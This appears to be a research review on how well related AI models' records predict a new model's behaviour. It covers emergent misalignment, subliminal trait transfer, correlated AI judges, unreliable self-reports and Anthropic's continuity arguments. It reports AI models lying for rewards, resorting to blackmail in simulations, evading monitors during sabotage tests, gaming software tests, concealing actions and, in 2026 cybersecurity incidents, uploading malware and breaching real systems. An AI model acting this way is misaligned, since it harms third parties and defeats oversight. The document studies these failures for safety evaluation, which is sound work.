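In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku left questions unanswered only when the prompt appealed to party loyalty, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so mainly when the prompt gave no motive. Across the experiments, Pate and colleagues found that refusals depended on the material and showed no clear pattern by family. Developers often change which prompts a model refuses, which may be why the older model's refusals predicted the newer one's so poorly.

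### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can give two nearly identical models very different dispositions, even when they learn from almost the same text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original emergent misalignment experiment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, and it then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. When they instead presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

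Later experiments follow much the same design. Researchers ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and sample many answers. Another model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which roughly means good intentions. *Position* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

Rates of misaligned answers vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models with narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sport. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *Position*, fine-tuning on odd but harmless tastes produced rates of 5.9% and 4.5%. These are low, but slightly above the 4.0% another group had found after training on deliberately bad code. A developer who fine-tunes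 a model on eccentric preferences may have no reason to suspect that its behavior in other areas has changed.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect was more severe in larger models, and in most cases stopping the training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest possible adapter. Some of the disagreement may come from the test questions, which strongly affect the measured rates. Either way, the parent's good behaviour is only weak evidence about a fine-tuned copy that no one has tested.

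The parent is still informative in another way. The persona study identified a small set of directions in the original model's activations that related to its character. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%. The parent therefore already contained the pattern that fine-tuning strengthened. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Studying the parent could thus help an evaluator decide which questions to ask the copy.

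Models that share a parent and had similar fine-tuning may be better guides to each other than the parent is. The medical, financial and sports models each shifted towards the misaligned answer in at least 49 of 50 fixed pairs of answers, although the researchers had chosen those pairs from the medical model's output. The type of bad example still matters, as models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things.

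### When a relative is a good guide

Related models are alike because they share training, so how alike they are depends partly on when their training diverged. Two models with the same pretraining but different post-training may have similar knowledge and favourite words but refuse different requests. Two copies of a finished assistant start out the same in all these respects. Models that diverged late are usually more alike, but emergent misalignment shows that a short final stage of training can outweigh everything they share. An evaluator therefore has to consider what the later training contained as well as how much there was.

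A related model is a poor guide to any behaviour that later training has targeted. If a developer notices that a model flatters users and trains its successor not to, the successor's rate of flattery depends on how well that training worked, which no one can infer from the predecessor.

The similarity between related models also depends on the behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that one general factor explained 60.2% of the variation. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others, and more capable models tended to do better overall (a correlation of .72). A related model of similar capability may therefore give a reasonable first guess for many behaviours. Self-preservation seemed to vary separately from the general factor, so a related model's good record on other behaviours is less reassuring about self-preservation.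 Where nearly all models behave alike, as with the reward hacking that the cross-model mean predicted well, an unrelated model may be just as good a guide.

To find out whether a related model's behaviour helps predict a model's own, researchers would have to measure that behaviour in many related and unrelated pairs and see whether the related pairs have closer rates. PhyloLM, the map of 32 models and the One-Word Census did not do this for lying, sycophancy or cheating. On the impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 behaved like its sibling and unlike the other companies' models. This result is encouraging, but one pair is too few to estimate how often siblings would behave differently.

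## How a shared training origin misleads both kinds of evidence

A model and four of its siblings might all report that they rarely flatter users. If all five learned from the same text about AI assistants, they would give the same report however often each one flatters users, so their agreement adds little evidence. Comparisons of behaviour have a similar weakness. Five related models might all pass a test because they learned how to answer it from the same training data, in which case five passes give an evaluator little more evidence than one.

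### Counting independent witnesses

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 shows how much correlated sources are worth. Suppose *n* reports have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of each pair correlate at *ρ*. If the errors were independent, averaging the reports would divide the variance of the error by *n*. Correlation makes the variance 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times larger than that, so the reports are worth only as much as

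*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Five siblings whose reports correlate at 0.8 in this way count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent witnesses. More siblings would barely help, because *n*_eff can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.25 here.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad tendency, and that one denial halves the odds. Five independent denials would lower the probability to about 0.3%. Five denials that provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones would lower it to about 5%, roughly the same as a single denial.

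The *ρ* in the formula is the correlation between the siblings' errors. If siblings all report a 30% rate and all have one, they agree because they are right, which does no harm. An evaluator therefore has to compare the reports with measured behaviour to estimate *ρ*. The calculation also assumes that the siblings share the disposition, since each is describing itself. The errors must also be equal in size, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, or the formula is only a rough guide.

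Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for self-reports, but it has been measured for other judgments. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected from nine independent judges. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. These models came from different companies, and sibling models would presumably make more correlated errors.

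### Where shared descriptions come from

Many models can come to describe themselves in the same way, as their denials of consciousness show. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, cites a survey by DeTure in which such denials were a stable policy across 115 models from more than 25 providers. This agreement is weaker evidence than 115 independent reports would be, because shared training origins may have produced it.

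Šekrst traced where the denials came from in Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small models whose developers have published versions from many points in training. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used in post-training. OLMo 2's dialogues contained thousands of times less text than its pretraining data, and someone had chosen every sentence in them. Training on the dialogues made first-person AI language the default. The next stage, which trained the model to prefer some replies to others, suppressed the remaining claims to be conscious.

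The habit was also shallow, since most of the trained self-description disappeared when Šekrst left out the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. Even the fully trained OLMo 2 described an ordinary human day when asked to write its own diary.

Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Showing that the models learned the words in training isn't enough to establish this, since people also learn the word "hungry" from others and then use it correctly. The stronger evidence is that the models' answers changed with the framing of the question and showed no sign of depending on any internal state. But none of the models had more than 1.4 billion parameters, and developers of frontier models don't publish the data needed to trace their models' answers in the same way.

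Text about AI can also change what models choose, so a shared description may be partly true. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with two options, one misaligned. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option.

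| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, yet some of the differences survived identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary web text. But the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so training text doesn't determine a model's later behaviour in any simple way.

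These scenarios fall between self-report and behaviour, because the model picks between two described actions without carrying out either. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. The results are good evidence that reading about AI changes such predictions. It is still unknown whether the same four models would differ as much if they had real tools and a real successor to design.

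### Self-descriptions inherited from other models

A model's training text mostly describes earlier models, so when asked about itself, the model may describe them instead. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they were, without the system prompt in which chat services normally supply this information. The models correctly identified their family, but not their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

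Models' mistakes about their version numbers are weaker evidence against their self-reports than they seem, because a version number is an arbitrary label that a model could hardly discover by introspection. Their estimates of their own abilities are stronger evidence. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from its small, low-cost tier, predicted similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models generally underestimated their own abilities.

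When Variengien then gave the models free access to the web and coding tools to test their own capabilities, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out its training cutoff and assumed it was a model released after that date. Variengien suspects that models base their self-descriptions on the earlier frontier models they have read about, and hardly at all on the millions of hard tasks they solved during training. Variengien presents these as quick results, so the details may not hold up.

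Some models identify themselves as another company's model. *Who do LLMs self identify as* covers 190 models, which answered short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages with no system prompt. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but wrong names made up only about 8% of all answers, and the median model gave one less than 1% of the time. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial questions, also found that models that misidentified their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

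A model can pick up a wrong name in at least two ways. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, notes that almost every early assistant called itself ChatGPT, because its training text contained hardly any other examples of an AI assistant. A model may also have trained directly on another model's outputs. The pattern of errors hints at the cause. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was almost always Claude, which suggests one dominant source. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time but spread its answers over more than a dozen names, as if it had no settled identity. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name only in Chinese, where text about assistants is more likely to be about DeepSeek.

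A wrong name does little harm, but other claims can come from the same source. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several forms of identity confusion, including a model claiming abilities that belong to a different model.

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, which reports tests from July 2026, gives the clearest case of models that describe themselves similarly but behave differently. Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, had both reportedly introduced themselves to users as Claude. On an eight-trait personality questionnaire, Kimi's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6's on seven traits, and GLM's matched almost as well. The models then faced five scenarios that offered a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager would hire only candidates who said they had finished summarising a document that didn't exist. With no system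 prompt, GLM lied in 63% to 69% of trials, Kimi in 1% and Sonnet almost never.

An evaluator who inferred honesty from the matching questionnaires would have been right about Kimi and badly wrong about GLM. GLM's rate did fall to 43% with a system prompt that contained only the date, and to between 20% and 40% when the model was told that it was Claude, ChatGPT or just a helpful assistant. The stakes were also fictional. But the questionnaire and the scenarios were compared under the same conditions, without a system prompt, so this can't explain why models that gave similar answers behaved so differently.

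GLM also seems to have learned what people think Claude is like. When told it was Claude, it wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its replies, compared with 1% for the real Sonnet.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design:

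1. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, and the researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training on numbers generated by a teacher model, a student model often names the teacher's favorite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, where the teacher favored wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after.

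Cloud and colleagues explained this by shared initialisation, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses a little algebra. Let **d** be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. On a given prompt, this shifts the teacher's outputs by *J***d**, where *J* records how each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same *J*. If it takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J***d**, and

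**d** · (*J*ᵀ*J***d**) = |*J***d**|² ≥ 0

so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's trait, even if the prompt was about numbers. For a student with different starting weights, *J* is different and the guarantee disappears. Cloud and colleagues' own tests found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Two 2026 papers dispute this account in opposite ways. If it were complete, an evaluator would have to worry about hidden inheritance only among models that share a base, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model.

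Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning through a small adapter. An adapter's rank is the number of separate directions in which it can change the activations. For wolves, the effect was absent at rank 2, strongest at rank 32 and weak again at rank 256. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. The student mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time when the system prompt called it ChatGPT in both training and testing, but only 0.9% of the time when the test used Qwen's usual system prompt instead. On this evidence, accidental inheritance through unrelated data should be rare even between close relatives, and an evaluator should worry more about text that openly describes or displays a trait.

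In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer needs neither an adapter nor a shared origin. They used small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions with different starting weights and training data. For each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers, they trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and by how much.

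| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

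The last column covers only the students that beat every control, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. The result means evaluators can't assume two models are independent just because their architectures and training text differ, if one has learned from the other's outputs. But the effect is so much weaker between unrelated models that comparing them still gives far more independent evidence than comparing models that share a training origin.

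Training all the weights removed the effect for Nief and colleagues but not for Tang and colleagues. Nief and colleagues mostly used chat assistants with 4 to 7 billion parameters, while Tang and colleagues found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model that had no post-training. Either result may depend on the models used. Both teams mostly studied trivial preferences, and a tendency to lie may not spread in the same way.

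Testing a student model only for its teacher's exact trait may miss what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 traits at a time, such as 30 favourite colours, in teachers and students with the same base model. In 75% of cases, another trait, often a similar one, gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green. A developer who found a fault in one model and checked its distilled successor only for that fault could therefore miss a similar fault that the successor had learned.

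### Related models as judges

Much of the evidence about how models behave comes from other models that grade their answers. These judges may show self-preference, rating their own answers above equally good ones from elsewhere. One possible cause is self-recognition, in which a judge identifies the text as its own and favours it.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) suggests that models recognize their own text too poorly for recognition to explain much. Models could generally name their own family but failed to identify their own text, and they attributed most of what they read to GPT or Claude. Their reasoning associated those two families with advanced systems and high-quality writing. If that association also affects grades, it would benefit any model that writes like GPT or Claude, including otherwise unrelated models distilled from them.

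A model can judge a related model too leniently without recognising it. Suppose a company trains two models on feedback from people who preferred answers that agreed with them. One model then flatters users, and the other, acting as judge, scores the flattery as tact. Hiding the models' names wouldn't help, because the leniency comes from the judge's standards.

The errors of related judges do overlap more. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at .53 between judges from the same family and at .34 between judges from different families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. If two judges each miss a fraction *p* of faults and their errors correlate at *ρ*, the chance that the second misses a fault that the first has missed is

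*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

With a hypothetical miss rate of 20%, this comes to 62% for a second judge from the same family, 47% for one from another family and 20% for an independent one. Using a judge from another family helps, but more than half of the excess over the independent judge's rate remains.

Kohli found a shared fault of this kind in models from different companies. On the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, "contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong answers, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of pairs overall. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because the judges' errors were correlated. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

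A judge can also make a model resemble it if developers train the model on the judge's ratings. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model pretrained on English text from before 1931. Its developers taught it to follow instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. An earlier, smaller version came out of this process answering in listicles, a habit it probably didn't learn from the pretraining text. If Claude later graded the model's style, it would partly be grading preferences that its own ratings had trained into the model.

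### Separating shared from specific evidence

The easiest control is to ask an unrelated model the same question. If models from other companies describe themselves as the target does, the description probably reflects what AI assistants generally say. The generic-agent question is a similar check. Using judges from different companies also helps show whether a result depends on the judge. GPT-4.1 did the original scoring in the tests of GLM and Kimi, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged a second round, agreed with 94% to 99% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on lying. Those verdicts are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one company's judge, although judges from different families may still share some errors.

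No modern model is fully unrelated to the others because, as Levine and colleagues point out, all of them learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. Researchers can get a cleaner comparison from models whose training differs in a known way. Talkie has a twin with the same architecture that learned from modern web text, so a self-description that only the twin gives would probably come from that text. But the two aren't fully separate, because some later history leaked into talkie's training data and its post-training relied on Claude. The four models that Tice and colleagues pretrained are better suited to testing the influence of text about AI, because their training was meant to differ only in that text. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and the models were tiny by current standards, so few developers are likely to do the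 same with a frontier model.

Re-measurement is more practical, since developers often change their models. On 17 July 2026, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers to a direct question. Three days later it did so in none of 40, probably because of a fix to the service. A self-description can change within days, and the new name alone is no reason to think the model lies more or less often than before.

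To test whether a self-report is specific to one model, an evaluator would have to measure both the report and the behaviour before and after new training, in that model and in a sibling that didn't receive the training. Suppose the retrained model gives way to users 20 percentage points less often and reports a drop of about that size, while the sibling's behaviour and report stay the same. General knowledge of AI assistants wouldn't produce that difference. As in the studies of installed tendencies, though, the new training data must not describe the intended behaviour.

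## How developers use the record of earlier models

Before its release, a new model has only been tested, whereas large numbers of people may have used its predecessor for real work for months. Anthropic uses the predecessor's record as evidence about the new model. It calls this inference a continuity argument and has included versions of it in its risk reports since 2025.

### The argument and its weak points

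The argument is about one kind of disposition, which Anthropic calls a coherent misaligned goal. A model with such a goal would pursue, across many situations, something its developers don't want, and would take opportunities to keep the goal secret.

1. Similarity: the developer trained earlier models in a similar way, and they were not dramatically less capable than the new one.
2. Visibility: those models could not have hidden a coherent misaligned goal throughout their wide use.
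3. Clean record: nobody has seen signs of such a goal in them.
4. Conclusion: the earlier models probably had no such goal, so the developer's training tends to produce models without one, and the new model probably has none either.

A hypothetical example shows how much each premise matters. Suppose the predecessor had a 10% chance of having a bad goal, and such a goal would have produced a warning sign 90% of the time. If nobody saw one, the probability that the predecessor had a bad goal falls to about 1%. Suppose the new model inherits any goal its predecessor had, and the changes in training have a 5% chance of creating a new bad goal. The new model then has about a 6% chance of having a bad goal, with most of the risk coming from the changes. A longer record without warning signs could never bring that probability below 5%. If a bad goal had only a 50% chance of producing a warning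 sign, the new model's probability would be 10%.

A developer can't easily learn from its own history how often changes in training create a bad goal. Even if none of its last ten releases had a bad goal, the chance of one in each release could still be as high as one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. To argue for a lower figure, the developer has to know what changed in training and have reasons to think the changes were harmless.

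Anthropic raises most of the objections in the table itself.

| Objection | Premise it attacks | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is much more capable, or its training was different | Similarity | The argument then deserves less weight |
| Someone tampered with the training data | Similarity | Safeguards make this less likely but can't rule it out |
| An earlier model had a bad goal but held back to avoid detection | Visibility | Very unlikely without some earlier failures that people would have noticed |
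| People missed the warning signs | Clean record | Staff, users and outside researchers all report odd behaviour |
| The model misbehaves only in rare circumstances | None, but the conclusion mostly doesn't cover this | The case is weaker here and depends more on safeguards |

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic (2025) published a trial risk report on Claude Opus 4, whose immediate predecessor was Claude Sonnet 3.7. People had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and Anthropic's staff had let it write code on the company's research systems. Researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for misaligned objectives in it and had found no sign of a viable attempt at sabotage.

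Anthropic also used Sonnet 3.7's record to judge its own tests. The model's behaviour had not changed in any major way between internal testing and public use, and the lesser faults that users found, such as writing code that did nothing except pass software tests, had generally shown up in internal testing too. This is arguably the most useful part of the argument, because even if Opus 4 turned out to be unlike Sonnet 3.7, there would be some reason to trust the methods Anthropic had used to examine it.

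Sonnet 3.7 helped to conduct and score the audit of Opus 4. The same record gave Anthropic some confidence in Sonnet 3.7 as a judge, but Anthropic relied mainly on dozens of hours of human review. This was wise, because related judges make many of the same errors.

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 were only roughly alike. In tests where a model had to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% to 16% of attempts and Opus 4 in 0% to 26%, depending on the setup. Opus 4 was slightly less likely to exploit flaws in its tasks and slightly more likely to resort to blackmail in extreme simulated scenarios. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI. Anthropic thinks they learned it from published transcripts of its research on earlier models, which had ended up in the training text. Developers can't predict a fault like that from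 a predecessor's record, because the text that caused it didn't exist when the predecessor was trained.

Anthropic wanted the report to cover later models as well, so it listed circumstances that would cast doubt on this. They include the following:

- Nobody has audited the new model's alignment. Only a small patch to a model that has already had an audit, using less than 5% of its fine-tuning compute, is exempt.
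- A new audit finds worrying behaviour that could lead to sabotage.
- The model's reasoning improves by at least as much as the best models improved in three months of early 2025.
- The model does far more of its reasoning outside readable text.
- Training uses at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, or pretraining brings gains equal to a fivefold increase in computing.
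- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does in a setting where it could commit sabotage.

Anthropic could draw on Opus 4's record when assessing Claude Opus 4.1, because it had built the new model in a way that should have left its behaviour much like Opus 4's. It ran a shorter audit to check. It could not rely on earlier models in the same way for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because both were better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable.

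These rules seem sensible, since a model similar to an earlier one needed less new testing but was still tested. Anthropic's reason was that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, which fits the experiments on emergent misalignment. The exact thresholds seem to be matters of judgment.

METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticises Anthropic for not making clear how much its conclusions depended on continuity and how much on test results or informal use. METR considered this a minor fault.

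METR also argued from the record of earlier models. It suspected that Opus 4 could recognise tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning, which would make the alignment audit less reliable. Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models made it less concerned. The argument from earlier models is fair to the extent that their record comes from real use, where a model has no test to recognise.

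The review also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check the similarity premise. Anthropic removed its estimate of the increase in computing between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 from the public report. METR saw the estimate but couldn't directly verify it. METR also relied on information that Anthropic had kept private when it agreed that the report covered Opus 4.1.

Even the developer may not know exactly how it trained a model. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the content of its models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. If a company can be mistaken about this, it can also be mistaken about whether it trained two models the same way.

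METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that its claims to have found none would be more convincing.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* and its broader *Risk Report*, both from February 2026, make the argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words, now with Opus 4.5 as the predecessor. Anthropic considered the two models similar enough in training and capability that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have a dangerous coherent goal. It added that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe.

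Anthropic combined the argument with an alignment audit and with evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable of hiding a bad goal from such an audit. It thought none of the three was sufficient alone.

Anthropic also described trying to create misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a coherent or subtle bad goal. In one project, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop it from readily revealing it. Unlike a clean record, these experiments give some idea of how close normal training might be to producing a misaligned model. But the models were less capable than Opus 4.6, and the researchers could only test changes they had thought of.

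METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) finds the evidence for Opus 4.6 generally clear but suggests more analysis in some places.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the argument "less overall weight" because capability had increased more since Opus 4.6 than between previous releases. Anthropic still found some reassurance because the parts of model development that matter most for alignment were similar. It redacted some of the details, so outsiders can't fully judge whether the similarity was of the right kind.

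Anthropic also changed its argument that a bad goal in its earlier models would have become visible. In February, it emphasised how widely people used those models. In April, it emphasised that they weren't capable of reliably hiding a bad goal during such heavy use. The April version is better, because wide use exposes a hidden goal only if the model is bad at hiding it. But it will be harder to defend once Mythos Preview is the predecessor, because Anthropic will then have to show that Mythos Preview couldn't have hidden a goal either.

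Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but had also seen it take misaligned actions to get difficult tasks done. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had concealed what they were doing. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models, which were less capable and more closely supervised.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The report uses experience with earlier models for a narrower purpose, as one of four reasons to think that the new models have no severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It assesses known faults separately, along with faults that appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic judges that earlier models' records make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely", while evidence from the new models' own training makes it only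 "somewhat unlikely". It also concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is an objection to the similarity premise.

Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The table shows how the argument and the rating changed.

| Report | New model | Weight of the earlier record | Overall risk rating |
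|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Opus 4 | Partial reassurance | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | One of three main claims, none sufficient alone | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Some evidence, with less weight than before | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | One of four reasons to doubt unknown pervasive misalignment | Low |

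METR's response in October was much less favourable than its response in 2025. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR says it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

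If limited capability is the main reason for a low rating, earlier models offer little reassurance about the next one. A developer might reasonably expect similar training to give a new model the same good intentions, but the developer is also trying to make that model more capable.

### The cybersecurity incidents

Events in 2026 tested this kind of inference. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

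In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

Anthropic identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which they dismissed or misread evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, in which they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. Yet Anthropic's pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment this severe.

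The records of related models showed what kind of fault to expect, but not how serious it would be. Anthropic could have used them to decide what to test for, but it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real.

When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. But a search that began with 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, found only the four incidents and nothing else as severe. A behaviour can be very likely in rare circumstances and still be almost absent from a model's record. A clean record is therefore much better evidence about goals that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere than about faults that need a particular trigger.

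The UK AI Security Institute found related behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests, which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. As in the other incidents, the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models.

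Mythos 5 also differed from its closest relatives, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's new exercise. A prediction of Mythos 5's rate based on either model would have been far too low. The general trend would have been no better a guide, because biased reasoning had mostly declined from one production model to the next. The figures need some caution because the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

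Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning. Adding more alignment training reduced it, which may explain why the newer models did better. But two training processes can look alike in most respects and still differ in the one that causes a fault, so a developer that doesn't know the cause can't be sure that the next model's training has removed it.

The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 shows that a model's record can include fewer incidents than occurred. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic only found it in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic therefore didn't know about the incident when it published its February reports on Opus 4.6, even though it was already in the company's files. Knowing about it might not have changed the conclusion, since Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the others.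 But the late discovery supports METR's earlier advice to look harder for incidents.

The incidents don't refute the narrow form of the continuity argument. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight, so its conclusion that the models had no coherent misaligned goal may well be correct. But someone deciding whether to give a model internet access also needs to know whether it will do damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, and the argument is much less reassuring about that.

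### Relying on what the models said

Anthropic's first account of the incidents also relied too heavily on self-reports. In July, it said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that the models often called the internet simulated in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

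It had changed its mind after several further tests on Mythos 5:

- Researchers reran the model from points in the transcript after adding evidence that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went on with the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, without the earlier conversation. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.
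- They asked the model about possible harm. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them.

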